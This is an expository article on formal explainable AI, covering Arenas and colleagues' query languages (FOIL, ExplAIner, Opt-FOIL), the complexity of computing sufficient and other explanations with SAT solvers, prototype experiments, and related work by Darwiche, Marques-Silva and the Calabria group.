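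The **quantified layer** adds AllPos and AllNeg. In this layer, "there is" can range over all partial instances, but "for every" can range only over those with a single defined feature. A model with n features has only 2n of these, so a program can go through them all. If AllPos and AllNeg are easy to check, every query in this layer is in NP, because the partial instances that make the formula true serve as evidence for a "yes" answer.

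The **top layer** lets users combine formulas from the quantified layer with AND, OR and NOT. NOT restores an unrestricted "for every", since "for every z, P" means "there is no z for which P fails". But users still cannot nest an unrestricted "for every" inside an unrestricted "there is", or the reverse.

A fixed query therefore needs only a fixed number of SAT-solver calls. It is a fixed combination of NP questions, so a program can solve each with one call and combine the answers. For example, to check whether {I, H, D} is a minimum explanation, the program first confirms without the solver that it is sufficient. It then calls the solver to look for a smaller sufficient reason. The solver returns {I, C}, so {I, H, D} is not minimum. A query with five such searches takes five calls whether the tree has ten nodes or ten thousand. However, the calls can get slower, because the formulas grow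 with the model and a solver's worst-case running time is still exponential.

Some kinds of explanation do not need an alternation, although they appear to. For example, a feature is relevant, in the sense Huang and Marques-Silva used to criticize SHAP, if it belongs to some abductive explanation. ExplAIner can test this by looking for a sufficient reason that contains the feature and stops being sufficient without it. It does not need to check all the smaller parts of that reason, as the obvious method would. Other features in the reason may be superfluous, but removing them cannot make this one superfluous.

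### Finding the best explanation

The fixed number of SAT calls is enough to check a proposed explanation, but finding one can be harder. If the query contains a "there is no", searching for an answer puts a "there is" in front of it, which brings back the alternation of quantifiers. Arenas and colleagues proved that for some ExplAIner queries, no algorithm can find answers on decision trees with polynomially many SAT calls, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

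They therefore defined a smaller language, Opt-FOIL, for computing explanations. Its queries have the form

min[condition, order]

where the condition comes from the quantified layer and the order, which determines when one explanation is better than another, comes from the atomic layer. With "y is a sufficient reason for x" as the condition, ordering by ⊂ gives an abductive explanation and ordering by ≺ gives a minimum one.

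The algorithm finds any explanation that meets the condition, then repeatedly uses the solver to find a better one until none exists. For the applicant with all four features, it might start with {I, H, D, C}, improve to {I, H, D}, then to {I, C}, and stop. The theoretical version builds each explanation one feature at a time. It uses the solver to check whether a solution exists with that feature set to 0, then to 1, and leaves the feature undefined if neither works. This takes at most two calls per feature.

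When the order is ≺, each improvement removes at least one feature, so there are at most n improvements. A badly chosen order might allow an exponentially long series of improvements, because there are 3ⁿ partial instances. Arenas and colleagues proved that with any order from the atomic layer, the number of improvements and the total number of calls are both polynomial.

Users can define their own orders for comparing explanations, such as one that ignores gender. They can also ask for a second explanation after seeing the first. If the first is {I, C}, the condition becomes "a sufficient reason that does not contain {I, C}", and the answer is {I, H, D}.

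### Which models qualify

These guarantees hold for any class of models on which AllPos and AllNeg can be checked in polynomial time. That includes d-DNNF circuits, because a program can fix the defined features and easily count the completions that the circuit accepts. AllPos is true if the circuit accepts every completion, and AllNeg is true if it accepts none. Decision trees also qualify, as do two restricted kinds of logical formula, 2CNF and Horn formulas. Perceptrons qualify too, since a program can check AllPos by giving each undefined feature the value that lowers the total most and testing whether the perceptron still accepts.

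For some models, such as formulas in CNF (an AND of ORs), AllPos is easy to check but AllNeg is coNP-complete. Users can still run queries that do not mention AllNeg, including the query for the minimum change required.

This condition excludes many of the models that people most want explained, including general neural networks. Checking whether a set of features is a sufficient reason means checking AllPos or AllNeg, and Barceló and colleagues had shown in 2020 that this is coNP-complete for multilayer networks. Users can still write the same queries about a network, but the bounds on the number of SAT calls no longer apply. If a network is small enough to compile into a d-DNNF circuit, as Bertossi and León did with binary networks, the bounds apply to the circuit.

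### Running the queries

Arenas and colleagues built a prototype for FOIL in 2021. It handles only the easy queries, those with one kind of quantifier. They ran 60 random queries on 24 decision trees trained on random data, with between 10 and 350 features and up to 1,000 leaves. Queries took 0.213 seconds on average and at most 2.5 seconds on a personal computer with 2 GB of memory.

The prototype also has a syntax that is easier to use, because FOIL formulas quickly become long and allow only yes/no features. A user can ask, for example, whether a model predicts good grades for some student aged 18 or under who is male or has internet at home. The program turns age into yes/no features by dividing it at the thresholds in the tree and in the query. If the tree tests for ages 16 and 24 and the query uses 18, there are four age ranges. Each of twenty handwritten queries took less than a second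 on trees with up to 400 leaves, trained on real student data.

The KR paper also covers queries that need a SAT solver. Arenas and colleagues wrote a program in Go that translates a query and a decision tree into a logical formula, which the user can give to any standard solver. To encode AllPos, the program marks every node that some completion could reach, then forbids reaching a leaf that rejects. Finding each successive explanation needs only one solver call, because the solver returns the solution itself.

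They tested it on MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, which they converted to black and white. Each tree had to recognize one digit. They also used synthetic data with random features and labels, which let them vary the number of features and the size of the tree. Each point in the synthetic results averages 8 inputs and 24 datasets. Queries took on the order of seconds on trees with thousands of nodes and hundreds of features. The time to find an abductive explanation depended strongly on the size of the tree, while the time to find the largest change that leaves the answer the same seemed to depend only on the number of features.

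The synthetic tests use random labels, which leave nothing to learn, so they measure only speed. The MNIST examples, which use trees with 500 leaves, reveal more about the models. In one, adding a single white pixel to an image of a 3 changed the tree's answer. In another, a set of pixels around the centre of the image determined every answer of a tree trained to recognize the digit 1, so cropping the borders would not change its answers.

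The program handles all the queries in the paper but does not cover the whole language. The general method for atomic formulas has such a large constant factor that it is useless in practice, so the programmers had to encode each common formula by hand. Users must also write their queries into the source code before compiling it. The program is still far from a tool for bank customers, and Arenas lists what a user-friendly language would look like among his open questions.

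### Adding probabilities

FOIL cannot express SHAP scores. Arenas and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that this would require a way to count completions and go through every set of features. ExplAIner can compare numbers of features, but it also has no operator for counting completions, and it has none for probability, which δ-sufficient reasons require.

In his 2025 slides, Arenas proposes adding a probability distribution over the features and allowing the classifier to be probabilistic. He thinks the right model for this is probabilistic circuits, which generalize Boolean circuits by computing probabilities with additions and multiplications. Suppose 90% of applicants have a stable income, and 70% of those have collateral, compared with 20% of the rest. A small circuit can compute the overall probability of collateral as 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65. Unlike the independent coin tosses in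 the SHAP example, this circuit reflects that people with a stable income are more likely to have collateral.

The idea continues Arenas's earlier interest in circuits. In 2024 he listed probabilistic models among those to explore, citing work on probabilistic circuits by Choi, Vergari and Van den Broeck. That year he also wrote *A Circus of Circuits* with Choi, Van den Broeck and three others, on the connections between decision diagrams, circuits and automata.

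The slides do not define the new language, but one natural step would be to add a predicate meaning "the model accepts a completion of x with probability at least δ". The argument that puts the quantified layer in NP needs only basic predicates that are easy to check, so it would still work for models where this probability is easy to compute. Fewer models would qualify, though. Requiring the predicate to be exact would exclude perceptrons, because AllPos is easy to check on them but counting completions is #P-complete.

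## Students, talks and use by other researchers (2020 to 2026)

Under the 2020 framework, one class of models is more interpretable than another if questions about it are easier to compute. The framework was also the subject of Subercaseaux's master's thesis at the Universidad de Chile. Pérez and Barceló, rather than Arenas, supervised this thesis, which started the work on explanations. Arenas had supervised Pérez's doctoral thesis, which, according to ANID, won the Universidad Católica's award for the best doctoral thesis.

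Subercaseaux explains the thesis to general readers in *Interpretabilidad de modelos de inteligencia artificial con garantías formales*. The thesis won first place in a Latin American contest for master's theses related to AI. Subercaseaux then began a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University under Anupam Gupta and Marijn Heule. Heule is an editor of the *Handbook of Satisfiability*, a standard reference on SAT solvers. The group's later query languages rely on these solvers.

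The article begins with a McDonald's ad on Twitter. Twitter explains such an ad by listing a few traits the advertiser targeted, here an age between 18 and 49 and a location in the United States. Not everyone with those traits sees the ad, so other factors must have mattered too, and the traits are not what formal XAI calls a sufficient reason.

One could instead measure interpretability by experiment, for example by asking people to predict a model's next answers. Subercaseaux objects that a result from one group of participants may not hold in general, just as timing two programs on one machine doesn't settle which algorithm is faster. The comparison is only partly fair because explanations are meant for people, whereas algorithms aren't designed for one particular machine, so how well people do with explanations is part of what one wants to know.

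The article's theorem about bias also needs correcting. A decision is biased if changing protected features would reverse it. Subercaseaux writes that this happens exactly when some minimum sufficient reason contains a protected feature, but the correct condition is that *every* sufficient reason contains one. For example, if collateral is protected, approving the applicant with all four features is not biased, even though {I, C} is a minimum sufficient reason and contains C. In general, if some sufficient reason contains no protected feature, its features guarantee the decision whatever the protected features are. If every sufficient reason contains a protected feature, the unprotected features together are not sufficient, so some change to the protected ones must reverse the decision.

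The minimum change required is easy to compute for both decision trees and perceptrons when all changes count equally. But some changes are harder to make than others (buying a house costs more than buying a car), and the article also shows that the problem becomes NP-complete for perceptrons when each feature has its own cost. Flipping the most effective features first no longer works, because an effective flip may also be expensive. The problem stays easy for decision trees, because a program working up from the leaves can add costs as simply as it counts flips.

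ANID's record lists 13 theses, three doctoral and ten master's, that Arenas supervised alone or jointly up to July 2021. Their topics include web data, Bitcoin's scripting language and temporal queries, but none is about explanations. The closest are two master's theses on counting, by Martín Muñoz and Luis Alberto Croquevielle, since SHAP scores and δ-sufficient reasons also depend on counting.

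Others joined for particular papers. Báez co-authored the FOIL paper, and Bustamante and Caraball co-authored the KR paper, but co-authorship alone doesn't show who supervised whom. Caraball also seems to have maintained the software, because the links to the Go program in Arenas's 2025 slides lead to repositories under that name.

### Talks and a seat on a policy committee

In his slides for a 2024 talk in Vienna, *The Role of Logic in Advancing Machine Learning*, Barceló gave three examples of what logic can do for machine learning, the last of which was query languages for decision trees. He had moved to the Universidad Católica by then.

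His first example was graph neural networks, in which each node in a graph of linked items repeatedly updates its state from the states of its neighbours. In 2019 Barceló, Monet, Pérez, Reutter and two others worked out which first-order properties these networks can express. They can express "this node has at least three red neighbours", which depends only on the node's neighbours, but not "there are at least three red nodes somewhere in the graph". They can express the second property too if every node also receives a summary of the whole graph.

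The second example was a simplified transformer in which each position attends to exactly one other. Transformers are the networks behind most language models. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and two others identified a large class of patterns that the simplified version can recognize. Monet and Kozachinskiy, who both wrote papers on explanations with the group, were therefore also working with Barceló on expressive power. The talk presents FOIL alongside these results, which supports the view that the explanation languages came out of research on what models and logics can express.

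Barceló wanted a declarative language partly because it would make optimization possible, as in databases, where the system looks for a fast way to answer each query.

Arenas gave his 2025 talk at the International Research and Industry Symposium on AI, to an audience that included non-theorists. He started with the loan example and ended with questions that his theorems do not resolve, such as how much detail different users need and how to prove that an explanation is trustworthy. His bibliography has four entries, two of them papers by the group and two by João Marques-Silva, a researcher in automated reasoning, and his colleagues.

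Arenas has been a member of the Chilean government's committee for developing a national AI policy since 2019. The policy, which Chile published in 2021, is a collective document, so its positions are not necessarily his. He also sat on an OECD expert group on digital skills for data-intensive science from 2018 to 2020.

### "Even if" explanations

Researchers at the University of Calabria have made the most direct use of the 2020 framework. In *Even-if Explanations*, Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2024) asked how much of an input can change without changing the answer. In their example, a company's model rejects only people who want both a part-time job and a salary of at least $5,000 a month. Someone who applies for a full-time, on-site job at a lower salary gets hired, and would get hired even if they asked for remote work and the higher salary.

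They call an input like this a semifactual if it differs from the original in as many features as possible. In the loan example, the bank would still approve the applicant with all four features if they had a bad credit history and high debt, but it would reject them if more than two features changed.

Alfano and colleagues then compared the same three kinds of model as Barceló and colleagues had, and found the same pattern as for the minimum change required. Deciding whether at least k features can change is easy for decision diagrams and perceptrons but NP-complete for multilayer networks. Their proof for networks starts from Independent Set, a close relative of the Vertex Cover problem about guards. The goal in Independent Set is to choose as many junctions as possible with no corridor between any two of them. If a network accepts exactly the sets of junctions with this property, then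 it accepts the empty set, and the accepted input that differs most from the empty set is a largest solution.

The definition assumes that bigger changes make more convincing explanations, which isn't always true. Suppose a bank rejects an applicant who has a stable income but none of the other three features. It would also reject someone who differs in all four features, because that person has no stable income. So the largest "even if" explanation reverses every feature of the application, and it explains almost nothing about the applicant's own case.

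To help with this, Alfano and colleagues let users say which features they would rather change, for example salary before type of contract. Checking whether an explanation is the best one under such preferences is coNP-complete for networks. If the user gives only a single ranking, however, a program can find a best explanation in polynomial time for perceptrons and decision diagrams. Arenas's language can express similar preferences in a more general way, through user-defined orders. His 2025 slides list "maximum change allowed", the Calabrian team's name for its problem, among the queries the language can express.

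Alfano and colleagues describe the link between interpretability and complexity as "a standard assumption". Barceló and colleagues had proposed the link more cautiously four years earlier. In a 2025 summary of the work, *Theoretical Basis and Computational Complexity of Semifactual Explanations*, Alfano, Greco and colleagues add that the complexity of explanations has received little attention, and cite three papers on it, two of them from the Santiago group. The small size of this literature may explain how quickly the assumption became standard.

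### Darwiche and the complete reason

*Logic for Explainable AI* (2023), a tutorial by Adnan Darwiche of the University of California, Los Angeles, for a logic conference, lists the 2020 framework among about ten papers on the complexity of explanations. Darwiche uses only one row of the table, the results on the shortest sufficient reasons in decision diagrams and neural networks. He does not discuss the framework's definition of interpretability, which the Calabrian team applied to a new problem.

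Darwiche has influenced the group more than it has influenced him. Its early papers use his term "sufficient reason". The circuits in its SHAP algorithm come from knowledge compilation, which studies how to translate formulas into forms that make hard questions easy to answer. Darwiche published the decomposable form in 2001, and a year later he and Pierre Marquis published a map of the forms and the questions each makes easy.

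His own theory starts from what he calls the complete reason for a decision, which is the weakest condition that guarantees the decision and can be built from the applicant's own feature values with AND and OR. For the applicant with all four features, the complete reason is the bank's whole rule, I AND (C OR (H AND D)). For an applicant with only a stable income and collateral, it is I AND C.

Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, showed that this one formula contains two kinds of explanation. Written as an OR of ANDs, the complete reason for the first applicant is

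(I AND C) OR (I AND H AND D)

and its parts are the two abductive explanations. Written as an AND of ORs, it becomes

I AND (C OR H) AND (C OR D)

and each part is a way to lose the loan. The applicant can lose the income, or the collateral and the good credit history, or the collateral and the low debt. Darwiche and Ji call these necessary reasons. Marques-Silva's team calls them contrastive explanations.

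A program can compute the complete reason in linear time if the model is represented in the right way, but Darwiche acknowledges that this reason may be too complicated for anyone to read. FOIL users instead ask for one explanation at a time and add conditions until they get the one they want.

The two approaches differ more when features have more than two values. Suppose a medical model groups ages into under 18, 18 to 39, and 40 or over, and divides body mass index (BMI) at 25, 27 and 30. It outputs yes for a patient aged 42 with a BMI of 28. The complete reason only repeats the patient's own ranges, an age of 40 or over and a BMI between 27 and 30. Darwiche also defines a general reason, which may use wider ranges. It shows that being at least 18 with a BMI of at least 27 would have been enough, and so would being at least 40 with a BMI of at least 25.

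For yes/no features, the complete and general reasons are the same. The Santiago group's theory assumes such features, and its FOIL prototype converts numbers such as ages into several yes/no features. Darwiche avoids this conversion because he thinks it affects what an explanation means, and he has seen random forests (collections of decision trees that vote) in which a single variable has thousands of values.

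### Marques-Silva and the use of solvers

Marques-Silva helped develop SAT solvers in the 1990s, before he turned to explanations. In *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, he points out that modern solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables, and he considers it a misconception that NP-hard problems are hopeless in practice. He thinks parameterized algorithms have advanced theory without a matching practical impact. Barceló and colleagues had used parameterized complexity only to classify problems, when comparing shallow and deep networks.

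Measuring interpretability by worst-case complexity has a real weakness, because it can class two kinds of model as hard even when one is much easier to explain in practice. Marques-Silva (2024) notes in *Logic-Based Explainability* that computing even one abductive explanation is hard for random forests. But his team encoded the problem for SAT solvers and can explain forests efficiently, while it has had much more trouble with medium and large neural networks.

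The Santiago group has since moved towards Marques-Silva's position. ExplAIner allows a fixed number of solver calls, and its queries include several kinds of explanation that his team developed. The group has also adopted some of the team's terminology, though unevenly. Barceló's Vienna slides still use "sufficient reasons", while Arenas's slides from the following year use "abductive explanation" and "weak abductive explanation".

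Both groups have also questioned whether decision trees are interpretable. Barceló and colleagues proved that finding a smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete on trees. Marques-Silva objects to the common practice of treating the path through the tree as the explanation. Suppose a tree for the bank's rule tests credit history first, then income, then collateral. The applicant with all four features follows a path with three tests, although {I, C} is enough. In larger trees, a path can contain arbitrarily many unnecessary features. The two objections are compatible, because a program can remove the unnecessary features in polynomial time but may still not find the smallest explanation.

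For neural networks, Darwiche's and Marques-Silva's groups have found different ways around the difficulty. Darwiche describes a method that compiles networks with yes/no inputs and simple threshold units into circuits. If the weights are whole numbers, the time to compile one unit grows with the number of inputs times the total size of the weights. The method has worked on networks with hundreds of inputs.

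Marques-Silva's team weakened the guarantee instead. A distance-restricted explanation has to hold only for inputs that differ from the original by at most a chosen amount. If only one feature may differ from those of the earlier applicant, who had all four, a stable income alone explains the approval, because the applicant would still get the loan after losing any one of the other three. If two features may differ, income isn't enough, because someone with neither collateral nor a good credit history would be turned down.

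Researchers can compute distance-restricted explanations with existing tools that search for adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that alter a model's answer. The number of searches depends on the number of features. This approach has made explanations feasible for considerably larger networks, but they may not hold for inputs further from the original. Arenas's 2025 slides list distance-restricted explanations among those his language can express.

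### Accounts of how the field began

In his surveys, Marques-Silva traces formal XAI to two teams that worked independently. Shih, Choi and Darwiche published a symbolic method for explaining Bayesian network classifiers in 2018, and Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva published a method based on logical abduction in 2019. Marques-Silva considers the two approaches equivalent but prefers abduction as the more general framework.

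Marques-Silva claimed more for his own team in two summer-school courses in July 2024. The slides for *An Overview of Symbolic Explainability* in Luxembourg (Marques-Silva, 2024) and *Logic-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* in Athens (Marques-Silva, 2024) both list the creation of formal XAI among the team's achievements. The surveys are more reliable on this point, because the 2018 paper came first and he himself cites it as one of the field's two origins.

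The Santiago group has a small part in this history. The 2024 survey cites three papers that Arenas co-wrote. Marques-Silva uses two of them to define SHAP scores, which he then criticizes, and the third is one of eight references on probabilistic and other approximate explanations. He does not cite the 2020 framework or FOIL, although the survey has passages on interpretability and explainability queries. In the passage on interpretability, he writes that it has no "commonly accepted rigorous definition". That is still true, since only a few papers have adopted the group's proposal, but a reader of the survey would not learn that the proposal exists.

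Kuldeep Meel has collaborated with both groups. He worked on probabilistic explanations with Izza and Marques-Silva in 2023, and wrote the 2025 paper on linear models with Subercaseaux and Arenas.
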